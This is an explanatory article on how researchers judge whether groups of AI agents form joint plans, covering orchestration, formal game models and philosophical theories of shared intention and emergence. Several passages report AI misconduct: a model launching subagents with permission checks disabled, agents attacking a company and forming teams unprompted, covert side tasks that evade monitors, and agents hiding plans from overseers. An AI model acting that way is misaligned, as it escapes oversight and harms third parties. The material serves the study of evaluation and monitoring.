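# Evaluating long-horizon coordinated planning by groups of AI agents

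## Groups of AI agents and the questions asked about their plans

An AI agent is a model, now usually a large language model, that acts in a loop to complete a task. It receives a description of the task and its surroundings, chooses an action such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes or someone stops it. A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another or a common outcome. Two agents that edit the same program form such a system even if neither has any information about the other, but two agents that do unrelated jobs on the same server do not.

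Groups of AI agents now work together for hours or days. Such a group may be following a joint plan, roughly a set of subplans that fit together and serve a common goal, or it may be producing orderly results without one. Researchers in a young branch of AI evaluation try to tell these cases apart and find out how far ahead a group can plan. They draw on game theory, statistics and older work on recognising plans from behaviour.

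### How developers arrange agents

Most commercial products use an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides the task and assigns the parts to workers. OpenAI's developer guide describes a main agent with tools to create, message, wait for and interrupt subagents. By default, up to six subagents can run at once, and the main agent combines their results. In one example from OpenAI's documentation, three agents review a change to a program, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests, and the system then reconciles their findings. The guide advises developers to delegate independent tasks and keep dependent steps in the main agent. Dividing a job this way requires little joint planning from the workers. If there is a plan, the orchestrator holds it, and a worker may be given only its own assignment.

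Agents can also work as peers. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a documentation page for the company's Antigravity coding platform, describes a team of named agents that divide a job among themselves and work on the parts in parallel. They coordinate by posting to a shared message board, and a verifier checks what they produce. In such a group, the division of labour can change as messages arrive, and the plan may be spread across many agents' notes.

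In the loosest arrangement, agents only share an environment. They are given no communication channel, but each can still affect the others by leaving files behind or using up resources. Such traces can turn into communication. According to the law firm Steptoe, an agent that was stuck without a file it needed during an OpenAI training run posted a note asking whether other agents had it, and the replies grew into a message board.

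### Memory, messages and records

A language model carries nothing from one call to the next except the text its software feeds back to it. The context window limits the length of that text. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the limit is one million tokens (words or pieces of words), according to IBTimes Australia's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet, With Swarm Tool*. A job of several days can exceed even that limit, so agents also keep notes in files, on message boards or in a scratchpad, a private text that the software shows the agent again at every step.

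*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a survival game in which these limits are explicit. At each step, every agent gets a fresh prompt with its last eight observations and actions, its teammates' messages and its own scratchpad. An agent can recall what it intended twenty steps earlier only if it wrote the intention down or a teammate repeated it. In OpenAI's product, each subagent has its own context, but all of them share a filesystem if the developer provides one, so agents can pass a plan through a file, and an evaluator who reads only their messages will miss it.

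Several kinds of record can help show whether a plan exists, including action logs and messages. Logs of actions such as commands, edits and purchases are the most reliable evidence, provided the evaluator can tell which agent did what. OpenAI's interface lets developers trace a command to the subagent that ran it. Messages reveal more about intentions but are often incomplete. According to OpenAI's guide, the live event stream is not a full transcript and can omit message content, though developers can inspect each subagent's saved history afterwards.

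A plan is most likely to appear in plain words in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. But the model can shape that reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model among the most capable that the company has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. OpenAI wrote in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that auditors need techniques beyond examining the chain of thought. The remaining option is to examine activations, the numbers inside the network as it computes. Developers already do this at scale for other purposes. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an account of the release of Claude Opus 5, describes a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) that screens every request for cybersecurity risks. However, outside evaluators of a closed model usually cannot see its activations.

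### Training and products, 2025–2026

In June 2025 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown compared AI systems to cavemen, isolated and without a civilisation, because attempts to make agents cooperate had not worked well. By September 2026 he was describing a different practice. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in October that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to reach objectives together.

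Brown called this very hard to train. Earlier reasoning models had learned to work alone, and messages from peers disrupted their reasoning. In a report on Google's research, VentureBeat describes a more general obstacle, which is that when several agents learn at once, each one's environment keeps shifting because the others are changing their behaviour. Some researchers train communication skills separately. In *Multi-Model Training for Multi-Agent Communication Skills*, a talk at ICLR 2026, Stengel-Eskin described games between a speaker model and a listener model that teach models to express confidence accurately and to resist bad persuasion while accepting good. How OpenAI overcame its own difficulties is not public, but Brown mostly credited more general and more powerful models.

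In May 2026, Google showed 93 subagents in seven roles building a working operating system in twelve hours from a single prompt (MCP Directory, *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours*, 2026). In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in a few days. Early testers of Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, reported that it delegated better to other agents, and one left it unattended for over 18 hours on a task across six code repositories, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). The coding company Cognition then introduced Devin Bots, which coordinate teams of agents over days or weeks and contact a person when they need a decision. UA.News' *Cognition startup unveils Devin Bots tool for managing AI agents* lists OpenAI's Dots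 and Anthropic's Duet as rivals.

Evaluation has moved more slowly. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (February 2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues complained that developers were building and testing AI systems in isolation, although the systems would soon interact. This is no longer quite true, since Anthropic's September 2026 system card has a section of multi-agent tests. However, the card lists them among its capability results, which don't show what a group will do when nobody has set it a test.

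### A model of the situation

Researchers often describe a group of agents as a partially observable stochastic game. Tessera and colleagues write it as a tuple $\langle I, S, A, O, \Omega, T, R \rangle$, with these parts:

- $I = \{1, \dots, n\}$ is the set of agents.
- $S$ is the set of states, each a full description of the world at one moment.
- $A = A^1 \times \cdots \times A^n$ is the set of joint actions. A joint action contains one action for every agent.
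- $O = O^1 \times \cdots \times O^n$ is the set of joint observations, and $\Omega$ fixes who sees what: in state $s$, agent $i$ receives the private observation $o^i = \Omega^i(s)$.
- $T: S \times A \to \Delta(S)$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action.
- $R^i: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}$ is the reward to agent $i$.

By step $t$ agent $i$ has a history $h^i_t = (o^i_1, a^i_1, \dots, o^i_t)$ of what it has seen and done. Its policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid h^i_t)$ gives the probability of each action after each possible history. A joint policy is the collection $\pi = (\pi^1, \dots, \pi^n)$, and over $H$ steps its value to agent $i$ is the expected sum of rewards,

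$$J^i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R^i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

Suppose a miner, a smelter and a smith have to make one iron tool. At each step the miner can dig or wait, the smelter can smelt or wait, and the smith can heat the forge, hammer or wait, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint actions. Ore that the miner digs at one step reaches the smelter at the next. Smelting turns the ore into an ingot, which is on the anvil at the following step and stays soft for that step only. Hammering works only if the smith heated the forge in the previous step, and the smith has enough coal to heat it once. Each agent sees only its own station. A finished tool gives all three a reward of 1.

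In one successful joint policy, the miner digs at step 1, the smelter smelts as soon as ore appears, and the smith heats at step 2 and hammers at step 3. Another successful policy does everything one step later, so the smith heats at step 3 and hammers at step 4. If the early miner is paired with the late smith, the ingot reaches the anvil at step 3, while the smith is still heating, and has hardened by step 4. The team then earns nothing, even though each agent's policy works with the right partners. The smith cannot avoid this by looking at the anvil, because at step 2, when it would need to start heating, the anvil is empty under both schedules.

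The miner can solve this problem by sending the smith a message. If the miner broadcasts a signal as it digs and the smith receives it at the next step, the smith can heat on receiving it and hammer one step later, no matter when the miner digs. The formal model needs no new parts, because sending a message is part of an agent's action and receiving one is part of its observation, as in ALEM. That game also contains similar dependencies, such as one agent gathering wood for a pickaxe that another agent later uses to mine stone.

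The rewards separate two of the failures that Hammond and colleagues distinguish. A failure to cooperate is miscoordination if the agents have the same goal, like the early miner and the late smith, and conflict if their goals differ. The third failure, collusion, is cooperation where people do not want it, for instance between competitors in a market. $R$ alone cannot identify collusion because it describes only what the agents gain, and the game does not specify what the people who deployed them would permit.

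### Can it, does it, and how would anyone know?

Three questions about groups of AI agents are easy to confuse: whether a group can carry out a long joint plan when asked (its capability), whether it tends to form one unasked (its propensity), and how an observer would recognise such a plan. Answering either of the first two depends on having an answer to the third.

Capability matters to builders because they pay for every agent. The record is uneven. Google's operating system and OpenAI's proof were successes, but an experiment in the game Minecraft went less well, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*. Fifty agents running GPT-6.1 Sol had three hours to build a civilisation. After zombies killed many of them on the first night, the group abandoned many of its ambitious projects, and at one point four agents spent eleven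 minutes appointing an operator for a single piece of fertiliser. Companies choose which demonstrations to publish, so the successes show that a feat is possible but are little evidence of how often agents achieve it. A failure under one prompt is also weak evidence, since better instructions might have prevented it. Nor does skill in individual agents guarantee that they will coordinate well. In ALEM, Tessera and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was second-best at the game's ordinary tasks but much weaker at the coordinated ones.

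A group's ability to coordinate openly puts a rough upper limit on its ability to collude. A group that cannot follow an open plan for an afternoon, even with every encouragement, is unlikely to follow a secret one for a week. This inference is weaker if evaluators made less effort to elicit the group's best performance.

Propensity differs from capability because a group may never do much of what it can do. Builders care about propensity because agents that organise themselves spend money and take actions that nobody approved. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 is better at delegating to subagents without being told to, a mild form of this behaviour that Anthropic advertises as an improvement. In a less welcome form, which Anthropic found through monitoring, Mythos 5.1 very rarely launched subagents with their permission checks disabled. Anthropic judged that the model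 was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. The hundreds of OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 formed teams without being prompted to. However, OpenAI now rewards cooperation in training, so a developer may have taught a tendency that no user requested.

Tests of propensity therefore have to create situations where the behaviour could arise without asking for it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the company has broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Impossible tasks are a sensible addition because a missing file prompted the first note in OpenAI's training run.

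Even in the smithy, an observer may not be able to tell whether the agents planned together. A smith with unlimited coal can heat the forge at every step until an ingot appears, then hammer. The group makes its tool on time, though the smith needed no schedule, message or information about the miner. Someone who saw only the finished tool could not tell this group from one that had agreed on every step. Copies of one model are also hard to judge, since they may act alike only because they share the same training and prompt. Builders need to tell these cases apart to repair a group that fails, because a bad plan and the lack of any plan need different fixes. An investigator who cannot tell them apart may accuse agents of colluding when they merely reacted to the same events, or may clear agents that did collude.

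The chance of detection also matters when a monitor finds no deceptive plan, because that result is good evidence only if the monitor would probably have caught one. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception or long-horizon evasion of oversight. It also ranks the model among the company's most capable at completing covert side tasks without detection, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. An estimate of propensity therefore has to come with an estimate of the monitor's chance of missing such a plan.

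## What makes a plan a joint plan

To estimate how often a monitor misses joint plans, an evaluator first has to decide what counts as one. Philosophers and computer scientists worked on this question long before language models, mostly with people, robots and simulated pilots in mind. They agree that coordination alone does not make a plan joint. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast ordinary traffic, where drivers obey the same signs and avoid one another, with a group of drivers who travel as a convoy. Cohen and Levesque disagree with other theorists about what distinguishes the convoy from the traffic.

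### Bratman's interlocking intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman starts with one person's plans. A woman who plans to visit her sister in Boston next month has left most details open, but the plan already constrains her. She has to find a way to get there, can't book a trip to Paris for the same days, and has no reason to reconsider without new information. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) argues that these ordinary demands can also keep a group acting together, provided that each member's intentions refer to the others' in the right way.

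The right way takes seven conditions in Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*. Applied to two people who share an intention to travel to New York, they are roughly these:

1. Each intends that the two of them go, which is more than intending to go oneself.
2. Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention. Two gangsters who each plan to drag the other along by force do not meet this condition.
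3. Each intends that their subplans mesh, so that both can carry them out. If one means to drive and the other to take the train, they have a problem to solve together, and tricking the driver onto the train does not solve it.
4. Each is disposed to help the other if help is needed and not too costly.
5. Each one's intention lasts only as long as the other's does.
6. Each responds to the other's intentions and actions in ways that keep the trip on course. Soldiers in a fight to the death also respond to each other, but not in the service of a common activity.
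7. All this is common knowledge: each knows it, each can know that the other knows it, and so on.

Bratman tests the list on a stranger walking down Fifth Avenue beside two friends. The stranger may know exactly what the friends are doing and choose the best response to it, so the three are in a game-theoretic equilibrium. But he only expects that all three will walk down the street. He does not intend it, and he would not slow down if one of the friends hurt an ankle.

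The earlier essay *Shared Cooperative Activity* (Bratman, 1999) focuses on cooperation. Two people can paint a house together without cooperating if neither cares what the other does. Cooperation also requires mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to supporting each other's efforts.

Bratman limits his account in two ways that matter for AI. He sets aside groups with a leader, such as an orchestra under a conductor. He also presents his conditions as sufficient but not necessary, and allows that other psychological mechanisms may play the same role. An evaluator therefore cannot conclude that a group of agents lacks a joint plan just because it fails the conditions.

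### The duty to tell one's partners

Suppose driver A leads driver B home until B recognises the way, and each intends to do this as long as the other does. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) argues that these intentions are not enough to make the drivers a convoy. If A realises that he doesn't know the route after all, nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. Even if both drivers behave well, B may misread a turn as a sign that A has given up, or may keep driving with a failing engine because A might misread a stop in the same way.

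Their remedy is the joint persistent goal. Write $B_x p$ for "agent $x$ believes $p$", $G_x p$ for "$x$ has $p$ as a goal", and $M p$ for "$x$ and $y$ mutually believe $p$". $\Diamond p$ means that $p$ will be true at some point, and $\Box \neg p$ that it never will. Agent $x$ then has $p$ as a weak goal if

$$(\neg B_x p \wedge G_x \Diamond p) \;\vee\; (B_x p \wedge G_x \Diamond M p) \;\vee\; (B_x \Box\neg p \wedge G_x \Diamond M \Box\neg p).$$

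An agent $x$ has $p$ as a weak goal if it is still pursuing $p$, or if it believes that $p$ is true or impossible and wants that to become mutual belief. Two agents have a joint persistent goal $p$, held for some reason $q$, if they mutually believe that $p$ is not yet true and that both want it. They must also keep mutually believing that each has $p$ as a weak goal until they mutually believe that $p$ is true, that it is impossible, or that $q$ no longer holds.

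The definition uses a weak goal because partners can learn different things. If only A discovers that the goal is impossible, A has to drop it, and the joint commitment ends, but A then has a new commitment to let B know. B can therefore keep working even if B suspects that A has stopped, since A would say if the work were pointless. When the goal is to perform an action together, Levesque and colleagues also expect an agent to redo its own part if its partner runs into trouble.

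The helicopter simulations in Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* show what happens without joint commitments. The simulated pilots at first followed coordination plans written by hand for each situation. In one run, a commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving his company at the battle position. In another, a company waited indefinitely for a report from a scout that had crashed into a hillside. Another pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the company planned a needless detour around it. Fixing each failure separately only uncovered more, so Tambe gave the pilots a general model of teamwork, called STEAM, based on joint intentions.

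The theory assumes that partners can always eventually establish mutual belief, and it doesn't account for the effort this takes. It also implies that two agents have no joint commitment if one merely suspects the other's motives.

### SharedPlans, which agents complete as they go

Most real plans are unfinished when work begins. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) builds its theory of SharedPlans around this fact. In its main example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate will make the appetiser, Dan will make the lasagne, and they will make the dessert together. Kate has settled on mushroom puffs but has not yet found a recipe. She doesn't need to know how Dan makes lasagne, but they must not both need the same pan at the same time.

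A group has a SharedPlan for an action if its members mutually believe in at least a partial recipe for it, meaning a set of steps and constraints that together amount to doing the action. The members must also intend that the group succeed and that their collaborators manage their steps, and individuals or subgroups must have plans for the steps. All of these can be incomplete. At the start, the group may have agreed only on how it will choose a recipe and decide who does what, and a plan can become less complete when a step fails.

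The theory distinguishes intending to do something, which commits an agent to work out how to do it and then act, from intending that something be the case. For example, Kate intends to make the appetiser and intends that Dan be able to make the lasagne. The second intention gives her a reason to free up the pan, offer help or warn him that the oven is broken.

Grosz and Kraus think Levesque and colleagues made the requirement to communicate too rigid. In Grosz and Kraus's theory, an agent that fails at its step will consider telling the others because it still intends that the group succeed. An agent that gives up on the whole project may leave without telling them, unless some other intention, such as working with the same partners again, gives it a reason to explain.

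### A joint policy for a common reward

Decision theorists define a joint plan as a joint policy that someone has chosen for a common reward, with no reference to mental states. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), the problem is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. The early schedule in the smithy solves that problem whether or not any of the three agents has a belief about the others.

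Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, define a team as agents with the same reward function and no private goals. They treat joint commitment and mutual belief as means of earning more reward, so they can measure how much each adds. They prove that constructing an optimal team is NEXP-complete without communication and PSPACE-complete with free communication, which theorists consider easier but still intractable. They also found that STEAM communicates more than is worthwhile in a significant range of settings. An evaluator who treats frequent status reports as the sign of a good team could therefore rank an efficient team below one that sends unnecessary messages.

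"A joint policy chosen for a common reward" is too broad a definition of a joint plan. Any set of agents has a joint policy, since whatever each agent does counts as its part. Only the requirement that someone chose the policy for a common reward then distinguishes a joint plan from any other joint policy, and the agents' behaviour may not reveal who chose it or why. A full policy also fixes a response to every possible history in advance, so it leaves the agents nothing to fill in.

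### Plans attributed from behaviour

The accounts built on intention and belief are hard to apply to language models because people disagree about whether models have either. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way around the dispute in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We take the intentional stance towards a system when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett thinks that if this reliably predicts behaviour that would otherwise be very hard to predict, the system has beliefs and goals in the only sense there is.

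Christian List and Philip Pettit applied a similar functional test to groups in *Group Agency* (2011). In their view, an agent has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to act on both. A group can meet this description with attitudes that most of its members reject. Suppose three AI agents will release a program only if its tests pass and its licence is in order. One agent believes both conditions are met, another believes only that the tests pass, and the third believes only that the licence is in order. Each condition has majority support, but two of the three agents oppose the release. If the group votes on each condition separately and acts on the results, it releases the program, so someone who inferred the group's decision from its members' views on the release would be wrong.

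Critics object that this makes agents and planners far too common. A thermostat acts as if it believed the room was cold and wanted it warmer, and a market brings bread into a city every morning as if it had a plan to feed the residents.

Dennett accepts the thermostat as a minimal case of a system with beliefs and argues that it differs from a person in degree. The device has one sensor and one response, and the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank. Its wiring explains everything it does, so attributing beliefs to it adds no predictive power. Attributing a goal to the market leads to wrong predictions, though the market's complicated workings make the idea tempting. If residents lost their income, a group that planned to feed them would look for another way to get bread to them, whereas sellers would send it to customers who could pay. Prices and the traders' own aims predict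 both outcomes.

This reply is convincing for thermostats and markets, but it gives no threshold. In practice, the test becomes whether assuming a joint plan predicts the group's behaviour, especially in new circumstances, better than the best explanation without one. A group can fail this test and still be highly organised, as collective behaviour that emerges without a plan often is.

### Three hard cases

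For AI agents, a broad definition is more useful than any one of these accounts. A joint plan is a set of subplans for several agents. The subplans may be unfinished, but they fit together and serve a common goal, and the agents or an orchestrator keep them coordinated. The requirement that subplans fit together comes from Bratman, and the allowance for unfinished ones comes from Grosz and Kraus. The definition leaves open who or what holds the common goal, which is where the accounts differ most.

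Suppose an orchestrator building a payroll program asks one worker for a function that reads dates, another for a table of tax rates and a third for a set of tests, without telling any of them what the parts are for. The workers do not intend that the group build a payroll program, so they fail Bratman's conditions, although he excludes groups with a leader anyway. They also have no joint persistent goal, because they have no mutual belief about the program. Grosz and Kraus would naturally describe the orchestrator as having an individual plan and contracting out some of its steps. A decision theorist would say the group has a joint policy, provided that the orchestrator or its developer chose the assignments for a common reward. Under the broad definition, this is a joint plan that the orchestrator holds. Evidence of the plan is more likely to be in the orchestrator's records than in the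 workers', and a worker that quits without notice shows little about it.

Identical copies of a model raise the opposite problem, because their choices can match without a joint plan. Suppose two copies, working in separate sessions, each have to store a file on one of a hundred servers, and both choose server 1. If neither has any information about the other, their shared training explains the match, and there is no joint plan on any of the accounts of intention. For a decision theorist, it also matters whether the developer trained the copies as a team. If so, the matching choice may be part of a joint policy, even though the copies have no mechanism for keeping their choices coordinated.

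The case is harder if each copy has been told about the other and chooses server 1 because the other will probably do the same. Bratman might accept this as acting together, since he counts spontaneous applause as a plausible case without any prior signal. Levesque and colleagues could not easily accept it, because a copy that found server 1 broken would have to tell the other and has no channel for doing so. Without a channel, the pair also falls short of the broad definition, since neither copy can learn of a change in the other's plan. Copies that reason alike also struggle to divide work, because with the same prompt and observations, both are likely to volunteer for the same job.

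In the last case, no agent holds the whole plan. Four agents are moving a company's database, and each has the instructions for its own stage and the name of the next agent. Grosz and Kraus explicitly allow for plans in which no single agent knows the complete recipe. Bratman's travellers must intend that their subplans mesh, but they need not know each other's details. Levesque and colleagues require only a shared commitment to the result. All three accounts require the four agents to share the goal of moving the database.

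If even the goal is missing from every agent's notes, the group can have a joint plan only on the decision-theoretic and functional views. It may have one on the decision-theoretic view because a developer chose the four local policies together, or on the functional view because the group reliably gets the database moved by another route when one is blocked. An investigator who reads the agents' files one at a time could find no sign of the plan in any of them and wrongly clear all four agents.

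### What an observer can look for

The accounts give six signs of a joint plan that an observer can look for without deciding whether the agents have minds: the agents take complementary roles, form compatible subplans, adjust to their partners, persist, repair the plan after failure, and tell their partners if they abandon it. Agents can show some of these signs by imitating teamwork from their training data or prompt, without pursuing a common goal. For a decision theorist, none of the signs is essential, because a good joint policy includes each one only where it raises the reward.

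Complementary roles are most central to the SharedPlans account, in which different agents or subgroups take on different steps. They are weak evidence of a joint plan because agents can easily produce them by imitating human writing, which often describes teams with a planner, a programmer and a tester. A prompt can also assign such roles to agents that never look at each other's work.

Bratman treats subplans that fit together as a mark of a joint plan, and SharedPlans requires them too. But subplans can also fit because the agents follow a familiar template, or because the environment makes coordination unnecessary. For example, a smith with unlimited coal can keep the forge hot until an ingot arrives, without knowing when that will be. A fit is stronger evidence of a joint plan when it depends on an arbitrary detail that the agents had to settle between themselves, such as which of two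 equally good file formats to use. Even then, copies of one model may choose the same format by default, without having agreed on it.

Adjustment to partners corresponds to Bratman's mutual responsiveness. But an agent that copies a leader adjusts in only one direction, and the stranger on Fifth Avenue adjusts to the friends for his own convenience. Better evidence would be an agent that changes its subplan to its own disadvantage because a partner's has changed, and a partner that does the same in return.

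Persistence is central to the joint persistent goal, and Bratman also expects intentions to be stable. But an agent that only imitates joint planning can easily persist too, since it may keep going only because its scratchpad repeats the same instruction at every step. The two accounts differ on when agents should stop persisting. In Bratman's account, one agent's intention lasts only while its partner's does. Levesque and colleagues hold that an agent should not stop because it suspects its partner has quit, and that only mutual belief about the goal or the reason for it releases the agents.

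All three accounts of intention support treating repair after failure as a mark of a joint plan. Bratman's travellers help each other, Levesque and colleagues have an agent redo its part, and Grosz and Kraus have the group revise its recipe. Repair is the hardest mark to imitate if the failure is new, because a memorised routine contains no step for it. The repair should also concern another agent's part of the work, since a programming agent that fixes its own broken test may just be finishing its own task.

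The distinctive feature of a joint persistent goal is that an agent that abandons it must tell the others. Language models can imitate the form of such notices very well, since they have learned from many messages in which colleagues report that something is finished or impossible. An observer should therefore check whether the notice is true, whether it reaches the agents that depend on the work, and whether they then change course. The absence of a notice is harder to interpret. It counts against a joint persistent goal, but members of a SharedPlan may leave without explanation, and agents that are hiding a plan from a monitor have a reason to hide their notices too.

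## Planned and emergent collective behaviour

Termites build elaborate nests, though no termite has a design for one. Theraulaz and Bonabeau write in *A Brief History of Stigmergy* that, to an observer, everything happens as if a coordinating agent sat at the centre of the colony. Groups of AI agents can give the same impression. An evaluator who sees agents divide up a job and finish it on time has to consider that the result may have been unplanned, or planned by a person outside the group.

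### Weak emergence

Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* distinguishes three senses of "emergent". In the broadest sense, a property is emergent if a whole can have it but its parts can't. For example, a circle has a shape, but the points on it do not. In the strongest sense, the whole has causal powers that its parts cannot explain even in principle. Bedau finds no evidence that this kind of emergence plays any role in contemporary science. He places weak emergence between these two.

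*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines weak emergence for a system $S$ whose parts change according to rules $D$. A large-scale state $P$ of $S$ is weakly emergent if it can be derived from $D$ and the system's external conditions, "but only by simulation". The external conditions are the starting state, any outside inputs and any chance events. Simulating $S$ means applying the rules one step at a time, so looking twice as far ahead takes about twice the work. If a formula gives $P$ directly, $P$ is not weakly emergent.

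Bedau's example is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives if two or three were. One pattern of five living cells, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so anyone can work out where it will be after a million steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, scatters debris in all directions. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever was to run it.

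He insists that this is a fact about the system, not about human ignorance, since even a calculator with unlimited power would have to work through the steps. Some philosophers disagree. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Wilson objected in 2013 that a definition based on what can be derived can only concern knowledge. Either way, an evaluator's surprise does not make a pattern weakly emergent, because the evaluator may have missed a quicker way to predict it.

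The bigger difficulty is that Bedau's definition has no condition about purpose. John Conway proved that gliders in his Game of Life can be arranged into a working general-purpose computer. Somebody who built one would have planned it in detail and might still have to run it to learn its output. A hundred copies of a model might all store their files on server 1 without anyone having planned it, yet anyone who had tested one copy could predict this. Weak emergence therefore doesn't settle whether a group had a plan. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes that a system's parts must jointly carry information that none of them carries alone, but this criterion doesn't settle the question either.

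In *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation*, De Wolf and Holvoet (2005) require that, in emergence, the individual parts have no explicit representation of the global behaviour. They point out that central control needs such a representation, for instance a plan. Coordination is emergent rather than planned when a group-level pattern arises from local interactions and no agent represented or aimed at that pattern beforehand.

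Self-organisation is a separate idea, which De Wolf and Holvoet define as a process in which a system acquires and maintains structure without external control. Whether control is external depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. Workers under an orchestrator are not self-organising, but the workers and the orchestrator taken together may be. A team that elects a leader and writes a schedule also meets this definition, but not the stricter one quoted in UFZ's *Definition Self-Organisation*, which requires the parts to follow local rules that make no reference to the global pattern. Agents reported to have "self-organised" therefore may or may not have had a plan.

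### Termites, footpaths and the side of the road

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term stigmergy in 1959 to explain how termites rebuild a damaged nest. A particular arrangement of material triggers a termite to add more. The addition changes the arrangement, which may trigger a different action by the same termite or another. The termites coordinate through the nest, and each can work as if it were alone.

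Theraulaz and Bonabeau count human dirt tracks as a similar case. One person flattens the grass while crossing a field, others follow because the flattened grass is easier to walk on, and eventually a path forms. Unlike termites, the walkers may each have planned a destination and even a route, but none of them needs to intend to make a path. Evidence that each member of a group plans is therefore not evidence that the group plans collectively.

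AI agents constantly leave traces in shared files and unfinished code. Some traces prompt further work, as the termites' building material does. For example, an agent sees a call to a missing function and writes the function. But a trace can also be a written plan, such as a file that lists who will do what tomorrow, so stigmergy alone doesn't show that the agents lack a plan.

Driving on one side of the road depends on expectations instead of traces. The standard analysis is the philosopher David Lewis's from 1969, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out. A regularity in how members of a population behave in a recurring situation is a convention if the following hold and are common knowledge among them:

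1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Everyone would prefer that everyone conform to some incompatible alternative, provided that at least all but one conformed to that.

The last condition makes conventions arbitrary. Driving on the left would work as well as driving on the right, and a driver keeps right because the others do. This doesn't require anyone to have agreed on it. David Hume gave the earlier example of two men who row a boat in time without having made any promise.

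Lewis's account of convention requires people to know a great deal about the conventions they follow. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated community whose members believe, for religious reasons, that no other language is possible. Their language still seems conventional, even though they know of no alternative. Other critics reject the requirement of common knowledge. If these critics are right, AI agents can share a convention without any information about how widespread it is.

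A shared signal can also coordinate agents that have made no agreement. Suppose two friends want to have dinner together, but one prefers Luigi's and the other Fabio's. Each gets 2 for meeting at their own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other place and 0 for eating alone. If they choose at random independently, with probabilities that give neither a reason to change, each can expect only 2/3. If both follow the same coin toss, they always meet and each can expect 3/2. Traffic lights coordinate drivers in the same way. An evaluator who finds no messages between two agents should therefore check whether both could see the same clock, random number or public file.

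### Four ways to coordinate

The distinction between planned and emergent behaviour is too coarse. Suppose ten agents have to search ten folders and end up with one folder each. A designer may have assigned the folders, in which case the coordination is prescribed and the agents need no information about one another. Or the agents may have negotiated who would take which folder by exchanging messages.

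They could also have coordinated tacitly, without messages. If all ten can see the same list of agents, each might reason that the others will use it and take the folder that matches its own position. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested something similar with groups of ten agents that each proposed a number. The numbers had to add up to a hidden target, and the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all of them react the same way, the total swings back and forth. When Riedl gave the agents different personas and told them to think about what the others might do, they settled into complementary roles. Personas alone made the agents differ from one another but did not produce complementary roles.

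Finally, the agents may have spread out without any of them intending to. If a folder responds slowly whenever another agent is using it, and every agent leaves slow folders, the agents will tend to end up in separate folders. As in the smithy, we can't tell from the result alone which of the four happened.

Real groups mix these cases, partly because coordination can start in one way and continue in another. Riedl instructed agents to think about others but did not prescribe the roles that followed. In OpenAI's training run, a message board grew out of one agent's request for a missing file. Once agents use such a board to assign work, they are planning, although nobody set out to create a planning body. Conversely, Sweden planned its 1967 switch to driving on the right, but drivers have since had their own reason to keep right, because everyone else does. A planned rule can also have effects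 that nobody planned, as when sellers program their pricing algorithms separately and prices rise together.

### Two arguments that go too far

One common argument concludes that a group had no plan:

1. No agent in the group represented the outcome beforehand.
2. A group plans an outcome only if at least one of its agents represented it beforehand.
3. Therefore the group did not plan the outcome.

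The second premise is the weak one because "the outcome" is ambiguous. If it means the whole arrangement in detail, the premise is false. Grosz and Kraus describe two cooks who plan a dinner together although neither knows the full recipe. If it means only the goal, the premise is much more plausible, but the evaluator must then show that no agent had that goal, which is rarely possible with incomplete messages and unreliable reasoning records. The plan may also come from outside the group, as it would if a developer had written the instructions for the four agents that move a database.

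People make the opposite mistake at least as often:

1. The outcome serves a goal of the group or its members.
2. An outcome that serves a goal comes about because someone aimed at it.
3. Therefore the outcome was planned.

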